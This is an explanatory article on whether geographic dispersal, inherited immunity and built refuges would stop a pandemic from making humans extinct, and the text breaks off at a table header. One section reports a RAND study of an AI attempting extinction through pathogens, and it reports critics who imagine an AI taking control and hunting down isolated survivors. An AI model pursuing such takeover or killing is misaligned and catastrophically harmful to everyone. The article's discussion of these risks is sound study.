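# Whether Dispersal, Immunity and Refuges Make Human Extinction by Pandemic Implausible

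## What a disease would have to do to kill everyone

Human extinction by pandemic means that infectious disease, natural or engineered, kills every human being. Nothing close to it has happened in recorded history. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people and the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population. Among other species, infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the extinctions known from 1500 to 2008, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). Most of the species that disease wiped out were amphibians, but one was a mammal, a rat on Christmas Island.

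Many writers doubt that a disease could drive humans extinct, because it would have to reach and kill everyone, or leave too few people to continue the species. Distance and isolation keep some people out of reach, and immunity keeps some of the infected alive. Refuges, which are places prepared so that the people inside survive a global catastrophe and help recovery afterwards, would add another group that the disease had to reach. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that the disease would have to evade detection, cures and other countermeasures. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a disease could also end the species, though more slowly, by making nearly everyone infertile.

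### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human, not just nearly every human. Civilizational collapse is the worldwide failure of government, industry, and food, water and power systems, with some people surviving. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse that humanity never reverses.

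Some philosophers see a great moral difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100% (summarized in the online entry *Derek Parfit*). He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction rules out every later generation. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, uses the same argument to support building refuges, and cites both Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

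Sagan (1983) estimated how much worse extinction would be than a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. If the population stayed at its present size and people lived about 100 years, some 500 trillion more people would be born over ten million years, which Sagan took as the typical lifespan of a successful species. By that count, extinction would be a million times worse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use one to two million years, the lifespan of a typical mammal species, which reduces the total by a factor of five to ten but barely changes the conclusion.

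The conclusion depends on treating people who never come to exist as a loss. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, point out that some ethical theories reject this and hold that extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering. Most people don't share Parfit's intuition either, at least at first. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave British participants a version of the comparison with 80% dead instead of 99%. Among those who ranked no deaths best and total extinction worst, 23% judged the step from 80% to 100% dead larger than the step from none to 80%. In a separate group that read a short reminder about the long-term future, the figure was 50%.

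For anyone who accepts Parfit's view, the most important number to estimate is how many people would survive. But a pandemic that spared a million people, though it would not cause extinction, would still be an existential catastrophe if their descendants never recovered.

### Counting the survivors

Two quantities determine how many people a disease kills directly. The attack rate is the share of a population that the disease infects. The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. For a population of N people:

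survivors = N × (1 − attack rate × infection fatality rate)

In a world of 8.2 billion people, a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000 alive. A disease that infected 95% of people and killed everyone it infected would leave 410 million. To leave fewer than 1,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99999% of people, which would leave 820. Even 820 might be enough for the species to persist, since Jebari puts the minimum at about 80.

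Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn against complacency by citing Native American peoples whom European diseases almost destroyed: the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. They also note that untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and that chickenpox can reach more than 95% of a population. No existing disease combines the worst of these traits, but they take each as evidence that an extreme is possible. Even a 98% loss worldwide, however, would leave 164 million people, more than enough to continue the species.

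The formula leaves out indirect deaths. A pandemic that killed billions could stop food production and medical care, killing people it never infected.

### Why an outbreak stops before it reaches everyone

The attack rate depends above all on how easily a disease spreads. Epidemiologists measure this with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. Growth slows as more of the people an infected person meets have already had the disease. Once fewer than one person in three is still susceptible, each case infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak starts to shrink, though it still infects many more people before it ends.

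A short equation gives the share who escape. Let z be the attack rate by the end of the outbreak, so that 1 − z is the share who never catch the disease. Each of the zN infected people passes the infection to R0 others at random, counting attempts on people who have already had it. That makes R0 × z attempts per member of the population. If they fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0 × z), by the standard formula for rare independent events. That chance must equal the share who escape:

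1 − z = exp(−R0 × z)

*Flow Redirection for Epidemic Reaction-DIffusion Control* (2022) credits William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick with the relation, which dates to 1927. Its solutions for a world of 8.2 billion people are as follows.

| R0 | Share never infected | People never infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 490 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 57 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 370,000 |
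| 16 | 0.00001% | about 900 |

The final-size equation implies that even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave survivors, because the outbreak would end once too few people were left to infect. The number of survivors depends heavily on R0. In a population of 8 billion, nearly 500 million people would survive at an R0 of 3, but only about 900 would survive at 16, which is within the usual textbook range for measles. The case against extinction by pandemic therefore can't rest on this equation alone.

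R0 also doesn't fully predict how a real outbreak will unfold. *Beyond R0* compares the 1918 influenza with the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Both had an R0 between about 1 and 2, yet Ebola infected only about a thousandth as many people. Better public health measures explain part of the difference. Another part is that most Ebola patients infected nobody while a few infected more than ten, which makes chains of infection more likely to die out early.

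### When the equation's assumptions fail

The equation assumes a single well-mixed population, in which a patient in Lagos is as likely to infect someone in Lima as someone next door. It also assumes that the disease enters once, that infection gives lasting immunity and that the disease has no lasting source outside humans. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, which in some cases would make human survival more likely and in others less.

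Real people live in clusters. The equation may be roughly right inside a cluster that the disease enters, but a cluster that it never enters loses nobody. Separation therefore raises the number of survivors while it lasts, but repeated arrivals make it less protective. A single infected traveller may infect nobody, and *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) treats every arrival as a separate chance for an epidemic to start. If each arrival has a 20% chance of starting one, ten arrivals have an 89% chance of starting at least one. A remote village that escaped the first wave might have been protected by distance or just by luck.

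People also differ in how easily they catch a disease. The most susceptible tend to catch it early, and those who remain are harder to infect. Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*, proved that, for the same average susceptibility, any such variation makes the epidemic smaller than in a uniform population. If R0 is 10 and susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, with many people somewhat below the average and a few far above it, their formula leaves 10% of people uninfected, or 820 million, where the simple equation leaves 370,000. But in their model, people with low susceptibility are safe only while total exposure stays low, and only those with no susceptibility at all are safe at any exposure.

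People who see a deadly disease spreading also tend to avoid each other, which usually means fewer infections. The simple derivation does not account for this. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* explains that it holds a person's risk from each infected individual constant throughout.

In an ordinary epidemic, people who have recovered slow the spread because they take up some of the contacts that infected people make. The dead can't do this, so for a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects, the equation holds only if the living meet fewer people as the population shrinks. If survivors instead gather together and keep up as many contacts as before, then in the same simple model a disease that killed everyone it infected and had an R0 above 1 would continue until nobody was left. People would probably scatter or hide, which would restore the protection, but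 that is a prediction about human behaviour and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

If immunity fades, people who survive one infection face the risk again. A disease that infected everyone alive in each of ten rounds, and killed half of them each time, would leave about 8 million people. After 23 rounds, fewer than 1,000 would be left. This assumes the odds of dying stay the same each time, which is pessimistic, since people who survive several infections are probably hardier than average.

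The most serious failure is a lasting source of infection outside humans, because animals, soil or water could keep exposing people who had escaped the original epidemic, even after human cases ended. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that a pandemic could kill everyone outside specially built refuges, but says a disease might reach even very isolated peoples through animals or the environment. Because of a similar worry, a group of scientists called in 2024 for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the group thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and bypass the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

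### Doubters and their critics

"No pandemic is likely to wipe out the human species," the immunologist Peter Doherty wrote in a 2013 introduction to pandemics, which Beckstead quotes. He reasoned that humans had survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern science. That record is good evidence about natural diseases, though any species able to look back on its history would have a record of survival. It is much weaker evidence about engineered diseases, which have no comparable record.

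Jebari cites extinction researcher Bruce Tonn's 2007 observation that few plausible catastrophes of any kind would kill everyone, and attributes this partly to humanity's large numbers and wide distribution. In *A singular chain of events*, Tonn and MacGregor (2009) wrote a scenario that does end in extinction, through three successive stages. The population crashes, civilization and technology regress, and environmental disasters then kill the remaining people, who are no longer equipped to cope. The last person dies by the year 3000. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease is more plausible as one contributor to extinction than as its sole cause, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path to extinction from a natural pandemic.

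Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept most of this, including that it would be hard for a disease to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance, and that there is often an evolutionary trade-off between lethality and transmission. But they think the risk, though very small, is still too large to ignore, chiefly because biotechnology might produce combinations of traits that evolution would not.

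Estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave a median chance of 2% that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own estimates range from about 1 in 60 million to 1 in 700,000 per year. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

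None of these numbers directly measures how well dispersal, immunity and refuges would protect people. In one calculation, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that 1 in 10,000 pandemics from research on dangerous pathogens would become an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". In another, they assume that 10% of biological attacks that killed more than 5 billion people would eventually lead to extinction. An attack that killed 5 billion people today would leave about 3 billion alive, and the 10% is a guess at the chance that these survivors would eventually die out.

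## Scattered populations and natural resistance

Humans have two unplanned protections against extinction by pandemic. People live on every continent and thousands of islands, some with almost no contact with the rest of the world. They also differ in how their bodies respond to infection.

### How distance breaks a chain of infection

A disease that passes only between people travels only as far as infected people do. If someone is infectious for one week and the next settlement is two weeks' walk away, they recover or die on the way. The disease reaches the settlement only if people travel in a group and infect one another in turn. Long sea voyages limited spread in the same way, since an outbreak could infect a whole small crew and end before landfall. Aircraft removed this barrier for places near an airport.

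Many diseases also can't persist in small communities. In 1966 the epidemiologist Francis Black compared island populations and found that measles persisted only where about 500,000 people or more lived. On smaller islands it ran out of people to infect and disappeared until a visitor brought it back. But this also leaves remote populations without immunity, because whole generations grow up without being exposed to the disease. When it does arrive, nearly everyone can fall ill at once, including the adults who would otherwise find food and nurse the sick.

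Few places are remote enough for isolation to protect them from a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list the 1918 influenza among the diseases that have reached virtually every human community, and it did so without passenger airlines. In Brevig Mission, a village on the Alaskan coast, it killed 72 of the 80 adults in five days. In April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, COVID-19 killed a teenager from the Yanomami, an Amazonian people. That August, ten of the Great Andamanese, a people of about 50 in the Indian Ocean, tested positive. In December, Chile's army reported 36 infections at a base in Antarctica. All these communities had regular contact with outsiders. It is unknown whether COVID-19 reached any fully isolated people, because nobody could test them.

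### Isolated peoples

Isolated peoples, who have little or no contact with outsiders, are the most likely to escape a pandemic. Beckstead cited an estimate that there are more than 100 of them and argued that infecting them all would take a special effort. They also know how to live without modern technology, so they wouldn't starve if the rest of the world's farms and factories stopped. He allowed that a disease might still reach them through animals or the environment, or that someone determined to kill everyone might seek them out.

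Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) gives a higher count of at least 196 groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Records have improved, so the higher count doesn't mean that isolation is growing. The organization, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights, attributes the better records partly to easier communications and government monitoring, and partly to pressure on the forests, which has forced some groups into view. The groups are also not completely isolated. Most have met outsiders before and now avoid them, and some share a language and territory with relatives who do have outside contact.

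According to Survival International, 95% of the 196 groups live in the Amazon, which leaves only about ten elsewhere. Their chances of escaping a disease are therefore not independent. A disease that established itself in a common forest animal might reach nearly all the Amazonian groups by the same route, and then their number would be little protection. Their number would matter much more if their fates were independent. Even if each group had only a 5% chance of escaping, the chance that none escaped would then be 0.95¹⁹⁶, or about 1 in 23,000.

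A single introduction of disease can devastate an isolated group. Survival International reports that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. That death rate would leave fewer than 100 survivors in a group of 500, which is roughly the number of Hongana Manyawa who live without outside contact on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. The diseases that kill newly contacted peoples are often ones that most outsiders survive, so a disease that was exceptionally deadly everywhere could kill an even larger share.

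Outsiders are also getting closer to uncontacted peoples. Logging directly threatens nearly 65% of the groups, drug traffickers threaten more than 30%, and missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. Survival International warns that almost half could be wiped out within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, who leads the secretariat of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse that forecast but agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point (*Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025). If the forecast is even partly right, the protection that isolation gives against a pandemic is weakening for reasons unrelated to disease outbreaks.

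### RAND's test of the dispersal argument

Most people who might survive through isolation aren't isolated now. They live in villages, on farms and on islands, and would have to cut themselves off once they heard about the disease. The possibility that they would do so is central to *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study examines whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate.

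In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer writes that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but Vermeer called pandemics "a plausible extinction threat". He thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle was that communities would "inevitably isolate themselves", so the AI would have to find another way to infect or kill them.

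The RAND researchers themselves were more cautious. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying that they could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They added that as people died, the power stations and data centres that the AI ran on would almost certainly shut down, yet it would still have to hunt for survivors. The Associated Press noted, in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), that humans still oversaw and carried out the attack in the study's pathogen scenario.

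"Inevitably" is too strong, because people can isolate themselves only if they learn of the danger in time, and a town that closes its roads still needs food, fuel and medicine for as long as the disease lasts outside. Only some communities would manage this, but extinction would require every one of the world's many villages and islands to fail. That is the paper's reason for considering extinction implausible unless someone deliberately tries to cause it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but note that no group with that aim has yet had the means.

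Critics of the study object that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone quickly. Conquerors usually take control by killing a small fraction of a population and frightening the rest into surrender. An AI that had already taken control could kill the people in isolated communities over centuries, by any method it liked. Dispersal would then offer little protection against it. But this objection is about what follows a loss of control, and the AI might not need a disease at all. The objection doesn't show that a pandemic alone could reach those communities.

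### Inherited resistance and earlier infections

Some people may survive a disease that reaches them because they inherited a trait that blocks infection. HIV, for example, usually enters immune cells by attaching to a surface protein called CCR5. A mutation known as CCR5-delta-32 shortens this protein, which then never reaches the cell surface. People who inherit two copies of the mutation, about 1% of those of northern European descent, are highly resistant to most strains of HIV. If 1% of people in Europe had a trait that protected them from a pandemic disease, it would spare more than 7 million people there.

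The protection is narrow, however, and a trait that protects against one disease may be useless or harmful against another. Some strains of HIV enter cells through a different protein and have infected people with two copies of the mutation. The mutation is also rare outside populations of European descent, and it makes severe illness from West Nile virus more likely.

Immunity can also carry over from a related infection. Cowpox, a mild disease, protects people against smallpox, which led Edward Jenner to develop vaccination in the 1790s. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, older people caught the new virus less often than the young, partly because many had been exposed to similar strains decades earlier.

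An engineered disease would weaken some of these protections more than others. Immunity from earlier infections would do little against an agent unlike any that people had met before. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an experiment in which researchers changed an animal virus so that it killed every animal it infected and made a vaccine ineffective. Inherited resistance is harder to anticipate, because doctors usually discover a protective mutation only after a disease has infected many people, and nobody could test a new agent against the full range of human genes beforehand. But some diseases may have no protective mutation.

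Rare resistance would protect far fewer people if several diseases spread at once. If one person in 10,000 could survive the first disease, one in 10,000 could survive the second, and the two traits were unrelated, only one person in 100 million could survive both, or about 82 people in a world of 8.2 billion.

### Why the deadliest diseases often spread less

Evolution offers a further protection, because a disease that kills quickly has less time to spread. In a simple model, the basic reproduction number is:

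R0 = people infected per day × number of days infectious

Someone who infects one person every two days for ten days produces five new cases. If the disease kills that person after two days, the number falls to one, and the outbreak can barely sustain itself. More severe infections may release more of the virus, which increases the rate at which a person infects others but shortens the time they have to do so. Natural selection therefore often favours viruses that cause moderate harm.

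In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw quotes the computational biologist Claus Wilke on influenza. Common seasonal strains infect the upper airways and pass easily between people. H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes the illness worse but limits its spread. Wilke sees no reason to think that AI could overcome this trade-off without long and expensive experiments, and regards COVID-19 as close to the worst a pandemic virus could do. Many COVID-19 infections were mild enough for people to ignore, which helped the virus spread.

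In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), the virologist Jason Kaelber calls this kind of dismissal complacent. He agrees that AI can't invent new viruses from nothing, but says it already helps moderately skilled people change the properties of existing ones. For one related task, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, he reports that the share of designs that work rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. This fits poorly with Wilke's confidence that attacks killing millions are not a worry for at least a few decades, but it does not show that anyone can combine the lethality of one virus with the contagiousness of another.

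The best test of the trade-off in the wild began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control a rabbit population in the hundreds of millions. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, strains that killed fewer rabbits, or killed them more slowly, had largely replaced the original, and resistant rabbits were multiplying. Rabbits are still a pest in Australia. But that adjustment took years, and a human pandemic might run its course before milder strains took over.

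The trade-off also depends on when a disease kills. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but usually only after about ten years, which leaves plenty of time to pass it on. Rabies escapes the trade-off because it spreads among dogs, bats and other animals, so human deaths don't slow it. But people almost never infect each other, so it is also very far from causing a pandemic. Even rabies may not kill everyone it reaches. In 2012 researchers who tested 63 people in two villages in the Peruvian Amazon reported antibodies to the virus in six who said they had never been vaccinated against it.

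### What disease has done to other species and to Native Americans

Disease has wiped out whole species, but usually species that lacked humanity's numbers and range. The rat that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention lived only on Christmas Island, which covers about 135 square kilometres, so the whole species was within reach of the harbour where black rats arrived by ship in 1899. The native rat was gone within about a decade. Researchers later found a blood parasite in museum specimens collected after the ship came, but not in earlier ones.

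Amphibians are a more troubling comparison because one disease has harmed so many species. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that a skin disease caused by two related fungi had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species and the presumed extinction of 90. Many of these species had small ranges or lived only in cool, wet mountains. The fungi can also live on amphibians that tolerate them and survive for a time in water, so they don't disappear when one species becomes rare. A disease that spreads only among humans couldn't persist in this way.

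Humanity's long survival is more reassuring about natural diseases. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* quotes Toby Ord's argument that a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century would not fit with how long humans and similar species have lasted.

The closest human comparison is the collapse of Native American populations after Europeans arrived, including the near-destruction of the Massachusett, Quiripi-Unquachog and Western Abenaki. Several diseases often arrived together or in quick succession, but disease was not the only cause. The historian David Jones argued in 2003 that poverty, hunger, war and displacement had made epidemics much deadlier, and that lack of immunity was too simple an explanation. Sick people also died because nobody was well enough to bring them food and water. Some of the recorded decline may reflect people who fled or joined other nations.

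These losses make a global pandemic look worse because they show how disease, hunger and social breakdown can compound one another. But the comparison is also too pessimistic in some ways. Each people lived in a limited area beside colonists who kept bringing in new infections, whereas a worldwide pandemic would have no unaffected outside population to keep reintroducing the disease. All three peoples also have living descendants.

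### When both protections fail

If a disease spread unnoticed, few communities would isolate themselves in time. HIV circulated among people for more than half a century before doctors described AIDS in 1981, and by then it had reached several continents. It still infects fewer than 1% of the world's adults, because it spreads mainly through sex, blood and childbirth. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) consider a worse case, an airborne disease that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. They propose looking for unfamiliar genetic material in waste from aircraft at ten major airports and in daily nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. A warning from this monitoring would give remote communities a chance to isolate themselves. Peoples who are already isolated would be protected even without a warning, unless the disease could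 reach them another way.

Animals could harbour a human disease. COVID-19 passed from people to wild white-tailed deer in North America and then spread among the deer. That spillover did little harm to people, but it shows how quickly a human disease can become established in wildlife. A disease that persisted in soil or water would create a similar problem, and Patel and colleagues include such an agent among their three scenarios. They think physical defences could work even then, though they assume a swift government response and wide public compliance.

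A pathogen that spread silently or had an animal host would still not overcome inherited resistance. Mirror bacteria, the subject of the 2024 warning in *Science*, might come closer to overcoming both dispersal and resistance. Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms build their proteins from the same form. The 38 scientists who published the warning feared that immune systems might not recognize bacteria built from the opposite form. Ordinary genetic variation might then save few people, because everyone's immune system relies on the same handedness.

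Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it was at least ten years away. Experiments with mirror-image proteins support part of their concern, since these proteins resist digestion and tend to provoke weak immune responses. It is less certain how well a whole bacterium would grow outside a laboratory, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. It might never spread far if it grew poorly, but if it grew well in soil, water and animals, distance would delay its arrival in remote places and might not prevent it.

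## Refuges built or prepared in advance

Distance and resistance protect people by accident, but people could design a refuge for cases in which those protections fail, such as when a disease spreads undetected or animals carry it to remote places.

Beckstead quotes two early proposals to build a refuge. In 2007 the researcher Jason Matheny wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of extinction threats. Matheny cited the economist Robin Hanson, who thought a refuge with as few as 100 people would make human survival much more likely. In a 2008 chapter Hanson reasoned that a disaster might leave the number of survivors close to the minimum needed to preserve humanity, so even a small refuge could determine whether humanity survived. He suggested populating it with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since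 100 people could not run an industrial society.

### Safety factors and safety barriers

Jebari supports refuges with an argument from engineering. He is concerned with "black swan" extinction events, which nobody foresees. Engineers know they can't list every way a complex system might fail, so they add protections that work whatever the cause.

One such protection is a safety factor, a margin between the load a structure can bear and the load its operators allow. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, the operators might limit it to 50, or even 10. Jebari regards humanity's large numbers and wide distribution as a safety factor. He thinks that diversity probably helps too, but that nobody can predict which kind will matter. Someone who thought only about pandemics would value variety in immune systems and might overlook a trait that matters more in another disaster.

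A safety barrier is an obstacle that should be able to prevent disaster by itself. Barriers work best when they are independent and different in kind, so that whatever gets through one doesn't automatically get through the next. Distance and inherited resistance don't fully meet this standard, because a single disease with an animal host and an unfamiliar biology might defeat both, whereas a sealed refuge wouldn't depend on either.

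*The Four Pillars* applies similar reasoning to biological defences. It argues that they should work against any agent, because no list of threats can be complete and most lists would probably have left out mirror bacteria. This is a good reason to consider refuges, but it doesn't show how much they would help. That depends on how many disasters would kill everyone outside a refuge and spare the people inside.

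### Jebari's shelter

Jebari's shelter would be underground and far from cities. It would house about 150 people aged 18 to 40, plus a few engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners. He takes the figure of 150 from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. Frozen embryos would add genetic variety.

The shelter would have provisions for at least a few decades. Residents would grow plants in water under artificial light and raise fish in tanks. Growing food this way would take too much electricity for diesel generators, so Jebari proposes a small nuclear reactor, such as a Toshiba design meant to run for 30 years without refuelling. The shelter would also store manuals, solar panels and manufacturing equipment for rebuilding on the surface.

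Residents could seal the doors from inside, since one infected person seeking safety could kill everyone there. They might also open the doors too early, perhaps to look for relatives. Jebari suggests a temporary automatic lock, triggered by a signal such as a stock market crash, or a rule that a majority must agree before the doors are opened. He concedes that too little is known about how people would behave. Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the 1990s, is one warning. Food was short, oxygen levels fell, and the crew suffered from depression and split into factions.

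Jebari bases his cost estimate for a shelter on an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a shelter would cost far less than the $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year, that he estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people. The comparison with a submarine is loose, because a submarine returns to port for food and repairs, while a shelter would have to operate for decades without outside supplies or repairs.

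### Constant occupation and the problem of rotation

A bunker that stands empty until an emergency offers poor protection against a disease that can spread long before symptoms appear, because someone who feels well could carry it inside. People already living in a sealed shelter when the disease emerged would not have caught it. Jebari raises the problem with empty bunkers as an objection to another of Hanson's ideas, selling tickets to shelters and using the prices to gauge how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

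But few people would agree to spend their whole lives underground. Jebari therefore proposes drafting residents at random, as for jury duty, and replacing them every year or so. Newcomers would first spend at least a few weeks in quarantine.

Rotating the crew partly defeats the purpose of constant occupation, because newcomers could bring in a disease that nobody has noticed. A few weeks of quarantine would reveal only a disease that caused symptoms, or that doctors could detect, within that time. If a disease stayed hidden for longer and 1% of people outside carried it when the crew changed, the chance that at least one of 150 newcomers was infected would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If only one person in 1,000 carried it, the chance would still be 14%. With one changeover a year, there would be a 50% chance that the crew changed while a disease was spreading unnoticed for six months.

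Several shelters with different changeover dates would reduce this risk. If 12 shelters each changed crews in a different month, a disease that spread silently for six months would expose only about half of them. This is compatible with Jebari's plan, since he thinks that rich and middle-income countries could each afford at least one shelter. A longer quarantine would also help. If each crew spent a year in a sealed annexe before moving in, only a disease that stayed hidden for more than a year could reach the shelter.

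Rotation also conflicts with Jebari's wish to keep the location a state secret. After ten years, about 1,500 former residents would know where the shelter was.

### Independence from the surface

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list the qualities a successful refuge would need. Like Jebari, they include isolation, secrecy, self-sufficiency, a continuous population, enough founders to repopulate the world, and seeds, tools and libraries for rebuilding. They add that a refuge should be accessible to people outside, desirable and pleasant to live in, and equipped to monitor the outside world so that residents know when to leave. Some of these qualities conflict. A refuge that is easy to reach is harder to keep secret, and late arrivals might bring the disease.

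Their highest standard is surface-independence, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. It would protect people even from a disease that persisted in animals, soil or water. Jebari's shelter would not meet this standard whenever its crew changed.

Food is one difficulty. Stockpiles take up space, and growing plants freshens the air but could make a refuge less independent of the surface. Chemical synthesis uses less energy, though the food may be less pleasant. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) examines a related method, growing edible bacteria on natural gas. Feeding the whole United States this way would take about 16% of its annual gas production and $530 billion in factories. A sealed refuge would need its own supply of gas, but the method might feed survivors outside if farming stopped.

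Underground refuges also have to get rid of heat. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If 1% of the electricity used to light crops ended up in edible food, feeding 150 people would take 1.5 megawatts of electricity, and a reactor producing that much would release about another 3 megawatts as heat. Nearly all of the electricity would also turn into heat, bringing the total to about 4.5 megawatts, as much as 3,000 household heaters give off. Rock carries heat away slowly, so Baum and colleagues suggest running pipes through it, or building near flowing groundwater or in ice. Making food by chemical synthesis would produce less heat because it wastes less energy.

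Refuges in space would be the most isolated and most expensive. Baum and colleagues propose reducing the cost by adding them to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for science, politics or profit.

### Beckstead's critique

According to Beckstead, building a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone. He sorted proposed disasters by whether they could meet the second and third conditions.

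| Type of disaster | Examples | What a refuge would add |
|---|---|---|
| "Overkill" | Runaway AI, alien invasion | Little, because people inside would die too |
| "Underkill" | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Little, because enough people outside would survive |
| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Little, because the damage would last too long |
| Intense destruction with sole survivors | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bombs | A great deal, if everyone outside died |
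| Food crisis or social collapse | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, severe pandemic | Possibly isolation and better coordination |

The case for refuges would be clearest if the people inside were the only survivors. Beckstead found only two known disaster scenarios in which this might happen, and he doubted both. They were a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and the use of cobalt bombs, which are nuclear weapons designed to produce long-lasting radioactive fallout. Nobody is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, and the fallout would probably not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

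Beckstead thought refuges were more likely to help after a social collapse. They would hold only a tiny share of the world's surviving people, food and tools, but might be the only places where a well-organized group had both food and tools. Even then, he guessed that ordinary biosecurity, or research on producing food in an emergency, would do more good.

He also pointed out that substitutes already exist. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with 4.5 months of food. Governments maintain bunkers for their leaders, and private companies sell shelters stocked for six months to five years. American nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people each and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. There are also farmers, survivalists and isolated peoples.

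Many of these substitutes suit a nuclear war better than a pandemic. Most bunkers stand empty, so they lack the protection that constant occupation is meant to provide. Submarines are better suited to a pandemic because some are always at sea with crews who boarded weeks earlier, but Beckstead questioned whether those crews included enough women to repopulate the world. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) argues that modified submarines could supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years, and perhaps food.

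Beckstead's case against refuges partly assumes that extinction is hard to cause. He thinks people in refuges would probably not be the only survivors of a pandemic, because isolated peoples and others would survive too, which would make refuges less necessary. His main reason for doubting the value of refuges would disappear if a disease could overcome distance and resistance, so his critique can't be used to show that humanity would be safe if those protections failed.

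He answers Jebari's argument about unforeseen disasters by saying that refuges would make little difference in most disasters on his list, so he expects the same of unforeseen ones. This is reasonable but weak evidence. Mirror bacteria, which became a prominent concern a decade later, might kill everyone outside a refuge, although they might also outlast any refuge.

### Places that kept a disease out

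Whole territories have served as refuges by closing their borders. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa, John Poyer, imposed a strict quarantine on ships, and the islands recorded no influenza deaths. A ship from New Zealand brought the disease to neighbouring Western Samoa. *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 19% to 22% of the population there died. The two territories had similar populations and climates, so the quarantine probably caused most of the difference.

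In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) looked for similar cases in the first two years of COVID-19. They focused on China and Western Australia, neither of which is an island. The official figures they give for 18 January 2022 include the following.

| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
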